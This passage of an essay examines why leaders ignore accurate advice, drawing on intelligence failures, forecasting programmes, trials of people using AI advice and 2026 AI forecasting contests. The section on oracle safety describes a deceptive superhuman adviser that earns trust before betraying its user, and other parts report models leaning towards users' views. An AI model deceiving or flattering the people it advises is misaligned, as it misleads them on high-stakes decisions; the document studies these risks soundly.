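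Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, because evidence is ambiguous and leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He thought the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always planning for the worst case, would take more time than leaders have or cause new problems. He also retells a story about a British Foreign Office official who retired in 1950 after 47 years. Each year the official had rejected his worried colleagues' predictions of war, and he boasted that he had been wrong only twice. He was therefore right about 96% of the time, but presumably missed both world wars.

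### Delivery: Israel in October 2023

More than a year before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence obtained Hamas's roughly 40-page plan for the attack. It described a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and remote-controlled guns along the border, and gunmen crossing on paragliders, on motorcycles and on foot. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that Hamas had just rehearsed much of this in a day-long exercise. A colonel replied that the scenario was imaginary. Hamas then followed the plan closely and killed about 1,200 people.

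There is no good evidence that Hamas's plan reached the Israeli prime minister before the attack. The officers who had it thought that Hamas could not carry it out and that Hamas did not want a war, so they saw little reason to pass it to their superiors. Israel had created a devil's advocate unit in military intelligence after the surprise attack of 1973, but the unit did not prevent the Hamas attack.

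Sending everything to leaders would not work either. Betts writes that he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his job, even as a junior member of the US National Security Council staff. An AI could read them all, and a leader could question it without waiting for a colonel to pass anything on. But in 2023 Israel's leaders were more worried about Iran and Lebanon than about Gaza, so an AI would have helped only if they had given it access to the plan and asked a broad question, such as which threat they were most underrating.

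### Belief: Stalin in 1941

Stalin received dozens of warnings before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Five days earlier, his security service sent him a report from an agent in the German air ministry that preparations for the attack were complete. Stalin wrote on the report that the agent was a "disinformer", not a source.

Stalin had some grounds for suspicion. Britain badly wanted the Soviet Union in the war, so a warning from Churchill looked like a trick. Several predicted dates had passed without an attack, and the Germans were spreading false explanations for their troops in the east. The head of Soviet military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, passed on accurate reports with the comment that they were probably disinformation. Golikov knew what Stalin wanted to hear, and Stalin had ordered several of Golikov's predecessors shot.

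A leader who suspects that agents are disloyal learns much less from their warnings. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack this month at 5%, and an honest agent would report an attack 90% of the time if one was coming and 10% of the time if not. One honest agent's report raises the chance to about 32%, and three independent reports raise it to about 97%. Now suppose the leader thinks that half of all agents work for a foreign power and would send the warning 90% of the time whether or not an attack was coming. One report then raises the chance only to about 9%. If the leader also suspects a single plot behind all the warnings, three reports raise it little more than one does.

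Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, compares failed warnings with successful ones and finds that success depends on precise tactical intelligence and decision-makers willing to listen. According to a review from Air University, Dahl thinks the main difficulty before conventional attacks is persuading decision-makers, whereas before terrorist attacks such as those of 11 September 2001, specific intelligence was lacking too. That fits Stalin, who had plenty of detail. It fits October 2023 less well, because the Israelis had obtained a very detailed plan for a terrorist attack, though without a date. Leaders' willingness to listen is also hard to test, because the clearest sign of it is that they acted.

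### Interpretation: Israel in 1973 and the Ardennes in 1944

Israeli intelligence trusted its best Egyptian source in 1973. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late President Nasser, had given Israel genuine documents showing that Egypt would not go to war until it had bombers and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. Military intelligence interpreted all other evidence on this assumption. But in late 1972 President Sadat decided to attack without those weapons, with the limited aim of crossing the Suez Canal. When Egyptian troops massed along the canal the following autumn, the analysts concluded they were on an exercise.

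An earlier false alarm also made accurate advice less persuasive. Betts notes that the Israeli command had thought war more likely in May 1973 than in October. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had taken the May alarm seriously and lost credibility with the intelligence officers when nothing happened. In October he was right but could no longer argue effectively against them. Betts also cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that a warning looks false if it leads the defender to prepare and the attacker then calls off the attack.

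The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that people fit new evidence to what they already expect, and that this is often reasonable. Unusual troop movements mostly do not lead to war, and an analyst who dropped a well-supported theory whenever something didn't fit it would be useless. This makes the Israeli mistake easier to understand, but it also means that similar mistakes are harder to prevent.

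Brenner adds a paradox named after the Israeli scholar Michael Handel. The riskier an attack appears, the less the defender expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. Egypt was the weaker side, so an attack looked irrational, and Israel had only about 450 men in its forts along the canal when Egypt attacked.

Allied intelligence made a similar mistake before the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944. Decrypts showed German fighters moving west, trainloads of troops heading for the front and requests for air reconnaissance of crossings over the river Meuse. None mentioned an offensive, because Hitler had kept the plan off the radio. Most Allied staffs concluded that the Germans were assembling a reserve to counter-attack when the Allies next advanced. A competent general short of fuel would have done that, and the Allies believed that the cautious Field Marshal von Rundstedt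 was in charge, when in fact Hitler was making the decisions.

Hinsley says that more careful use of Ultra might have prevented this setback, though that is easier to see afterwards. A better reasoner would probably have helped more here than at any other stage. The important facts were already in the files, and an AI without a career to protect could have kept looking for other explanations of them.

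### Decision: Arnhem

The Arnhem operation of September 1944 went ahead even though some people had interpreted the evidence correctly. Field Marshal Montgomery planned to drop airborne troops on a series of bridges in the Netherlands, the last of them over the Rhine at Arnhem. Decrypts and reports from the Dutch resistance indicated that two SS armoured divisions were nearby, though both had lost most of their tanks in Normandy. General Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, flew to Montgomery's headquarters to suggest changing the plan, and later recalled that Montgomery ridiculed the idea. Major Brian Urquhart, the airborne corps's intelligence officer, obtained photographs of tanks near the landing zones and kept warning of the danger. A senior medical officer sent him on sick leave. Of about 10,000 men who landed near Arnhem, fewer than 2,500 got back across the river.

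Montgomery had some reason to take the risk. A bridge over the Rhine might have let the Allies end the war in 1944, and they had already cancelled more than a dozen airborne operations that summer. With a more accurate estimate of German strength, he would have known better how likely he was to fail, but he would still have had to decide how much risk the bridge was worth.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, make this distinction central to their view of AI in war. They argue from economics that when something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so it should raise the value of good data and of clear judgement about what to do with a prediction. An article in The National Interest, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, gives an example. An AI can predict rain, but a person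 has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying an umbrella.

If p is the chance of a loss L, and a precaution such as an umbrella would prevent it at a cost of C, the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C. Prediction supplies only p, not L or C. In an earlier and longer version, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay called human judgement both an organisational strength and a strategic liability.

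Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing mainly about systems that infer predictions from data. A question-answering AI could also estimate L and C, propose cheaper precautions and point out where a plan conflicts with the leader's own aims, which would leave the leader less to judge than they suggest. But somebody still has to choose the aims, and a leader set on a bold move may not ask for a second opinion.

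### Ukraine in 2022

By autumn 2021 the United States and Britain had good evidence that Russia was planning to invade Ukraine. President Biden himself decided that Washington had to act on it, according to the BBC's *Ukraine*, a reconstruction based on interviews with people involved. In early November he sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to warn that the Americans knew. The Americans and British then briefed their allies and published much of what they had learned.

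Many allies doubted the American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. French intelligence could see the Russian troops, but thought that trying to conquer Ukraine would do Russia so much harm that Vladimir Putin would choose another option. It was right about the harm but wrongly assumed that Putin saw it too. Officials also remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, and the Americans could not show all their evidence without endangering their sources. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the morning of the invasion and had to be evacuated by road.

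Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had a further reason to resist. In January 2022 he complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic. He later said that if he had warned the public in October, people would have fled and Ukraine would have lost $7 billion a month. By his figure, about five months of open preparation would have cost $35 billion. If preparation would have prevented $100 billion of losses (an invented figure), starting in October would have been worthwhile only if the chance of invasion was above 35%. Starting one month ahead would have cost $7 billion, so a chance above 7% would have been enough. Some Ukrainians were angry when he explained why he hadn't warned them, because they had lost the chance to move their families to safety.

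The warnings still did some good. Ukrainian commanders moved aircraft and air defences shortly before the attack. Britain flew in about 2,000 anti-tank missiles in January, and Western governments had time to agree on sanctions. Leaders often act on advice only in part, and here several governments took precautions against an invasion their leaders did not really expect.

### Execution: the attack on German oil

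A leader can accept accurate advice and give the right order, but a subordinate may not carry it out. In 1944 decrypted messages showed that bombing synthetic oil plants was leaving the German forces desperately short of fuel. That September the chief of the British air staff, Charles Portal, made oil the first priority. But Arthur Harris, who ran Bomber Command, thought oil was the latest in a series of supposed cure-alls and preferred to bomb cities. In the last three months of the year about 14% of his bombs fell on oil targets and 53% on cities.

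Bad weather was partly to blame, since crews could not always find a refinery through cloud. But Portal also argued with Harris by letter all winter, and when Harris offered to resign, Portal kept him. Hinsley believes that if nobody had disputed the significance of the intelligence, a more forceful attack on oil might have shortened the war. Portal would have had the same trouble with Harris if an AI had only advised him.

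### How American agencies treated better forecasts

These cases are all well-known disasters or near-disasters, so they show how advice can fail but not how often it does. In a less dramatic case, American intelligence agencies spent ten years testing better ways to forecast and then hardly used them.

In 2010, US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Participants used points instead of money to buy and sell shares in events, such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. If a share pays 1 point when the event happens, a price of 0.60 implies a 60% probability. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts.

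Researchers tested the market on 99 forecasts taken from 41 of the agencies' own reports. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each one implied. The market's estimates missed the outcome by 30 percentage points on average, and those the analysts drew from the reports missed by 42. The comparison is shaky because it relied on five readers, and because their own forecasts, made before they opened the reports, were about as accurate as the market's on another standard measure. The market was not especially accurate either. Of 15 events it rated as 60 to 80% likely, only four happened.

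The agencies also paid for a public forecasting tournament, which the Good Judgment Project won. Led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, the project trained volunteers, put them into teams, gave the best forecasters more weight and pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock as putting the project's lead over the official control group at 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

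Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, report that its best method was 34.7% more accurate than the agencies' market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) explains that this doesn't prove talented amateurs beat analysts with access to secrets, although people often retell it that way. When the volunteers used a prediction market too, they did about as well as the analysts, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Much of the lead came from a better way of combining judgements, which the agencies could have copied.

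US intelligence agencies did not copy the forecasting tournament's method. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the tournament and the prediction market. None knew of a finished intelligence report that used the tournament's method, and one estimated that only 10 to 20 had ever cited the market. The National Intelligence Council handed the market back to the agency that had developed it, which decided that running it was not its job, and the funding ran out in 2020.

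| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office was responsible, and analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Policy-makers did not find a numerical probability useful |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Few people knew the forecasts' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Analysts had no time to experiment |
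| Lack of transparency | 8% | Officials distrusted a method they could not follow |

Some interviewees thought managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes. The market also gave a junior analyst's opinion the same standing as a senior analyst's, which threatened people who had built careers on their expertise. One former analyst had assumed the market was for bored colleagues without a real job.

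These percentages are rough. Samotin and colleagues found many of the interviewees through earlier contact with the forecasting projects. They mainly asked how to make such programmes permanent, so the answers describe remedies as much as causes. The low figure for transparency is particularly doubtful, because most interviewees, when asked what a report should include alongside a forecast, wanted to know how the forecasters had produced it.

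One interviewee argued that few important decisions depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is true of many decisions, but the difference matters when the threshold for acting lies between the two. For example, a precaution that costs 30 and would prevent a loss of 100 is worth taking if the chance of the loss is 40%, but not if it is 20%. Another interviewee had a more serious complaint, that the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". The designers favoured questions with measurable answers, which were often not the questions that policy-makers had.

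Horowitz had earlier proposed a theory of "adoption capacity" to explain why armed forces take up some innovations and not others. He argued that an organisation needs enough money to buy the innovation and enough flexibility to reorganise around it. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing, yet long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, which Horowitz attributes partly to their settled ways of operating. The prediction market was also cheap, but the agencies failed to reorganise around it. A government with exclusive access to an excellent AI would probably have the same difficulty, because the AI would threaten far more careers than the market did.

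### When advice does get used

Britain learned to use Ultra within about two years, by the fighting in Egypt in the summer of 1942. The war gave its commanders a strong motive to learn. A decrypt was also easier to use than a probability, because it might give a tanker's port and sailing date, and an officer could find out within days whether it was right.

Ultra also had a powerful patron in Churchill, who read decrypts every day. When four leading code-breakers wrote to him in October 1941 that they were short of staff, he ordered that they get everything they wanted. Many of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought the prediction market had lacked a senior champion of this kind. Skill at using a source can fade, however. By the time of the mistakes at Arnhem and in the Ardennes, two years after the improvement in Egypt, the Allies were winning and expected little from the Germans.

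A single ruler who trusts an adviser can avoid much of this loss. If each of the five stages preserves 80% of good answers, about a third survive all five (0.8⁵ = 0.33). If the ruler questions an AI directly and it explains what its answers imply, little is lost in delivery or interpretation, and about half survive (0.8³ = 0.51). The share would be higher still if the ruler trusted the AI. The stages are not really independent, so these figures are rough, but reducing the loss at any stage should still let more good answers through.

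But Stalin was a single ruler too, and he read many of the reports himself. His power did not make him more willing to believe them, and it gave people like Golikov a reason to agree with him. An AI would not be afraid of being shot, so it might give such a ruler more honest advice than any official would, but the ruler might still ignore it. Brenner gives the recent example of President Trump, who was certain in 2026 that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz.

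*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an essay by a developer of forecasting tools, also predicts that trust will come slowly. It notes that when leaders choose badly, someone has often already recommended the right choice, and the leaders ignored it because of ideology or a conflict of interest. The essay's guess is that even if AI advances very fast, building a capable AI strategist and getting institutions to trust it might take about three years.

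Brenner holds that AI cannot cure closed minds, but expects a future AI to be "wonderfully persuasive" and notes that existing systems can change people's political views. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the other two. An AI that can change voters' minds might also have persuaded Israel's intelligence chief to change his. It could also persuade people when it was wrong, and a ruler who had come to rely on it would have fewer advisers left to object. Persuading the ruler would not be enough if a plan depended on someone like Harris.

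## Experiments on people who are given AI advice

Experimenters can give an AI adviser to a random half of a group and compare the two halves, which can't be done for historical cases such as Stalin's in 1941. The most informative trials also test the AI alone on the same task. If the AI gets 90% of the answers right and the people using it get 80%, those people are wasting some of its advice.

Many of the trials used models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what an AI can do in late 2026. The trials are better evidence of how people treat an adviser that knows more than they do, which has probably changed less.

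### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists measured this long before chatbots existed. A participant makes an estimate A, sees a recommendation R and then gives a final estimate B. The *weight of advice* is

(B − A) / (R − A)

which is 0 if the participant ignores the advice and 1 if the participant adopts it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as the typical average. Suppose a president puts the chance of an invasion at 20% and an adviser puts it at 80%. With a weight of 0.3, the president ends up at 38%.

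People listen more to advisers they think are good, but not much more. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Even with a good adviser, the president's estimate would reach only about 49%, so the president would still reject a precaution worth taking only above 50%.

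Averaging one's own estimate with an adviser's is sensible when the adviser is no better than the person asking, but it sacrifices accuracy when the adviser is much better. Suppose the person's typical error is 3, the adviser's is 1, and the errors are independent. Someone who gives the advice a weight of 0.48 has a typical error of about 1.6, while someone who copies the advice has a typical error of 1.

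*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two likely reasons people give advice too little weight. They stay too close to their first estimate, and they know their own reasoning but not the adviser's. An AI can explain its reasoning, which should help with the second problem. Better information about the adviser's record may not be enough, though. In one experiment in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants knew how accurate they and the adviser were and still trusted themselves too much. Across the paper's experiments, participants missed an average of 13% of the accuracy they could have gained.

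People can also trust an adviser without being influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot, a person or no one before deciding how much money to donate. They rated the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but all three groups donated about the same amount. The chatbots had recommended almost the same amounts as the humans, partly because they adapted to each user's point of view. Participants also thought advisers who agreed with them were less manipulative. This suggests that an AI that aims to please could become a ruler's preferred adviser without changing the ruler's mind.

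### Doctors with a chatbot

In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 diagnosed cases significantly worse than GPT-4 did alone. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the doctors with GPT-4 also did not clearly beat doctors who had only conventional resources. In a later trial on treatment decisions, GPT-4 improved doctors' scores, but they took longer and still did not necessarily outperform the model.

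One explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to question the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) therefore had 70 American doctors paste the whole case into a customised GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first and then consulted the AI improved from 75% to 82%. The AI alone scored between 87 and 90%, not significantly more than the doctors who used it. A better procedure thus recovered most of the loss without a newer model.

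In the same trial, Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. From the transcripts, it appeared to lean towards those answers anyway. Anyone who tells the AI what they think before asking may therefore get a response biased towards their own view.

Two trials from 2026 used newer models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors 16 dermatology questions each. After answering, the doctors saw the answer of a system built on Llama-4 Scout, with links to its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The trial's counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have done better by copying it every time. In another 48 cases the AI was wrong but the doctor's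 first answer was right, so doctors who always recognised the better answer would have scored 94%.

The doctors often could not tell whether the AI's answer was better than their own. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. Doctors who thought at least one source supported the AI accepted 77% of its useful corrections, but kept only 8 of 23 correct answers when it was wrong. Those who saw no support accepted 34% of the corrections and kept 23 of 25 correct answers. The numbers are small, and doctors who found a source convincing may already have been less sure of their own answer. Still, *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) finds that doctors want transparent evidence before they accept a chatbot's conclusion in a high-risk case, and evidence that looks good can apparently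 persuade them to accept a wrong answer too.

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a model called RaDaR. The 76 doctors who completed the trial diagnosed five cases each. Those with RaDaR and internet search got 49% right, compared with 28% for those with internet search alone, and took no longer. But the doctors with RaDaR were highly confident in 66% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27% in the other group. They therefore made confident mistakes in about 33% of all cases, compared with about 20% for the other group, even though they made fewer mistakes overall. A leader who takes big risks only when confident could make more bad gambles with an adviser like this.

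### Members of the public with a chatbot

The largest loss was in a trial at Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them descriptions of patients. Participants had to name the conditions each patient might have and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. A fourth group could use any method it liked, and mostly searched the internet.

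When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the group without the models. They were also no better than that group at choosing what to do.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so incomplete or misunderstood questions eliminated roughly a quarter of the correct answers. Users then left out about half of the correct answers they did receive. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress. Users were also poor at choosing among the suggestions, since 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with only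 39% of those on the users' final lists.

The models caused some of these failures. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A newer model should make fewer such mistakes and ask more questions, but even a perfect model would need to get the facts from the user. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that standard tests skip this stage, because somebody has already turned the patient's vague worry into a well-organised case.

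### Advice that people have to carry out

It is easier to score a diagnosis than how well someone runs a business or a country. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, measured what happened when people acted on AI advice. The researchers gave a random half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an assistant built on GPT-4, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

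On average, the AI advice had no detectable effect on revenues or profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups differed in which suggestions they carried out, but do not seem to have differed in the questions they asked or the advice they received.

Blackwell's result that advice cannot hurt applies only to people who know how reliable the advice is, and the weaker owners apparently could not tell which advice to ignore. The difference between the groups is more certain than the figure for either one. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might give fewer harmful suggestions. Even so, this trial is the closest one here to a leader's situation, because the owners had their own money at stake and no list of correct answers.

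Following good instructions can also take skill. In 2025 the research group Active Site tested whether language models helped novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* shows that the models helped less than most forecasters had expected. This result applies more to amateurs than to states, because a government that asked an AI for an invention would give the design to trained scientists.

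### Forecasting with an assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities, including the rouble's exchange rate and the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. One group consulted a version of GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. Another consulted the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect how often similar events had happened. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

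The good adviser reduced people's errors by 24% and the bad one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One question, about the computing power behind Bitcoin, distorted the comparison. Without it, the good adviser improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

Surprisingly, even the deliberately bad adviser helped, perhaps because a rough number is useful to people with little idea of the answer. They also seem to have discounted its worst numbers. When asked directly, the adviser overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, but its users did about as well on that question as the control group. The analysis left out the most extreme answers, so it may have missed some people who believed the adviser. Still, the habit of discounting advice, which makes people waste good advice, also seems to give them some protection when the advice is bad.

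That protection was worth having in 2023, when the model was an unreliable forecaster. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters, so an ordinary user now loses more by discounting the AI's advice. Combining people and AI does not reliably solve the problem. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared prediction markets in which people, AIs or both bet on whether scientific findings would hold up when repeated. The best kind of market varied by field.

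### An adviser too capable to check

In the medical trials, the researchers knew the right answers. But a leader with an AI far better than any human expert would have nobody who could check its answers, and might not know whether they were meant to help or harm the leader. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying this situation with chess, where machines are already far stronger than people.

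In their design, a player gets one adviser, chosen at random. It is either friendly and tries to help the player win, or deceptive and tries to make the player lose. Both kinds are much stronger than the player, who knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one it is. The deceptive kind is common enough that always obeying would be worse than always ignoring the advice. On each turn, the player picks a move before seeing the advice, then either keeps that move or switches to a suggested one. This shows how often the advice changes the player's move.

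Miller and colleagues would first train AIs to fill all the roles, using the self-play method behind the chess program AlphaZero, and bring in human players later. They would train the opponent separately so that it would not adapt to the advisers. They would mainly measure how high the probability that the adviser is friendly must be before the player stops ignoring it.

Whether a player should obey an adviser who may be deceptive depends on the player's position. Suppose a player wins 50% of games alone, 99% when obeying a friendly adviser and 1% when obeying a deceptive one. Obeying improves the player's chances only if the adviser is more than 50% likely to be friendly. If the player is losing and has only a 10% chance of winning alone, obeying helps once that likelihood passes about 9%. A ruler who is about to lose a war or be overthrown might reasonably follow an adviser that a secure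 ruler would ignore.

The deceptive adviser has to recommend good moves for a while to earn trust, and those moves may help the player into a winning position. The friendly adviser's best move may look bizarre to the player, and a deceptive adviser could offer the same justification for a bad one. The friendly adviser may therefore have to suggest weaker moves that the player can understand, which wastes some of its superiority even though it is completely honest.

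In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a small 2023 experiment with human advisers, a weak player faced a computer with help from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. He won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had tried to discredit a move the honest adviser supported by making up a warning that the queen could get trapped. The warning turned out to be correct and saved the player from a serious blunder. Later the honest adviser proposed a pawn push that would have won simply, but the player rejected it because it looked suspicious.

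The player found it much easier to judge suggested moves than to think of them, which is encouraging for anyone checking a superior adviser. But the liar he trusted most had planned to advise him honestly at first and betray him later, and the computer collapsed before the betrayal. In the second game, a near-beginner with little time left followed a liar into a losing capture that the honest adviser had called a horrible blunder. The organiser ran only those two games, and none of the advisers was close to superhuman, so the question Miller and colleagues asked is still open.

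### From short trials to a leader with a staff

A head of government would avoid some of the losses in these trials. Officials could write up the question carefully and attach the relevant files, roughly as the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial did by pasting in the case. They could ask the same question in several ways and notice if the answers conflicted. They could also take longer than the doctors in Chen and colleagues' trial, who spent less than four minutes on each case. After months of use, they would know which subjects the AI handled well, at least where events soon proved it right or wrong.

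A staff can also make things worse. Officials who know what the leader wants may build it into the question, and the AI may then repeat it as if it were an independent opinion. General expertise doesn't guarantee that someone will use the AI well either, since neither Everett and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues found that experienced doctors clearly benefited more than junior ones. Nobody in the medical trials was trying to deceive the AI or had a career that depended on rejecting its advice.

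The right comparison probably depends on the question. For a technical problem with a checkable answer, a well-organised staff should lose little more than the doctors did. For a choice of strategy, the Kenyan trial is the better comparison, and it suggests that an AI would widen the gap between good and bad leaders more than it would help all of them.

### Whether the gap is closing

| Trial | AI used | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
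|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, naming conditions | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Better than with AI | Under 34.5% | 94.9% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | Llama-4 Scout with sources | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

For doctors, the gap between the AI alone and the person using it seems to have narrowed since the first GPT-4 trial. But the trials used different tasks, and Everett and colleagues narrowed the gap by changing the procedure rather than the model. *AI Consilium* also cites reviews from 2026 in which doctors with a language model did better on average than doctors without one, though the results varied and the risk of bias was substantial. There is no good evidence that the gap has narrowed for the general public.

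Better models could even widen the gap between the AI and the people it advises. If Chanda and colleagues' AI had always been right and the doctors had still accepted 64% of its corrections, they would have scored about 90%, ten points below the AI instead of five. To keep up, people would have to defer more as the AI improved. They may well do so once it has a long public record of being right, but these trials cannot show that, because none used an AI close to the strongest of late 2026.

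## What holders of stronger AI have gained so far

The staff of a few companies use the strongest AI models before anyone else can. Outside partners and governments get access, or hear about results, when a company lets them. This is a mild form of exclusive access, and it offers the first evidence about holders of AI rather than of broken ciphers. The evidence covers only a few months of 2026, and some of it is secret.

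### How good AI forecasts are

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has held contests between AI programs, or bots, and professional forecasters since 2024. In spring 2026, 173 bots gave forecasts on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, also combined.

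On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 50% and the professionals 60%, the bots score −18. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each contest.

| Contest | Bots' average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
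|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The two teams are now too close to tell apart with so few questions. The spring result is consistent with the professionals being almost five points better, or with the bots being about two points better. Individual professionals still have a small edge over individual bots. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in the summer four did.

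Bots have also started to win contests that anyone can enter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot called laertes leading the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August, and AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September. A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds forecasting bots, now thinks they are close.

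A leader who combined the ten best bots would therefore get forecasts about as good as those of a team of ten hired professionals, and the bots could answer far more questions. A single bot would do slightly worse than the team. In the spring, the best one averaged −4.5 against the professionals. Even the combined bots are well short of an adviser more accurate than any expert on every subject.

AI has gone further in mathematics, where it now solves important problems that experts had failed to solve. For example, OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that computer scientists had long used to argue that certain problems are hard. Mathematical answers also suit a cautious holder, who can have a proof checked at once but must wait to find out whether a forecast was right.

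### Forecasting skill is for sale

Nobody has exclusive access to a good forecasting bot. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring contest, combined rented language models with commercial news and search services. Anyone can copy the eleventh-place program for free.

Downloadable models also do fairly well. Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same instructions but different models or research tools, and scored them against one another. The best used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and averaged 11.3 points. A bot using DeepSeek 3.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came fifth with 7.2, and the margins of error overlap. For the first time, none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten of the full contest, so how builders use a model may now matter more than which model they have.

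Some builders have made money from their bots. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, met a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder's AI was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both results but allows that the second could be luck. The first is unlikely to be luck, because a gambler making fair bets would turn $35 into $2 million only about once in 57,000 attempts.

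But the Kalshi profits cannot keep growing this fast. Another seven months at the same rate would turn $2 million into $114 billion, and a prediction market pays its winners out of what other people lose. The founders will also increasingly bet against other people's AIs. Like the traders who knew about secret coups, they have become richer without gaining any visible political power, which is grade 0 on the scale of effect.

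### What a lead of a few months is worth

Developers have a more exclusive advantage in the models they have not released, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute had tested it by the end of April 2026, and *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) still describes it as unreleased on 29 July. Anthropic and those it chose therefore had the model for at least three months while the public did not.

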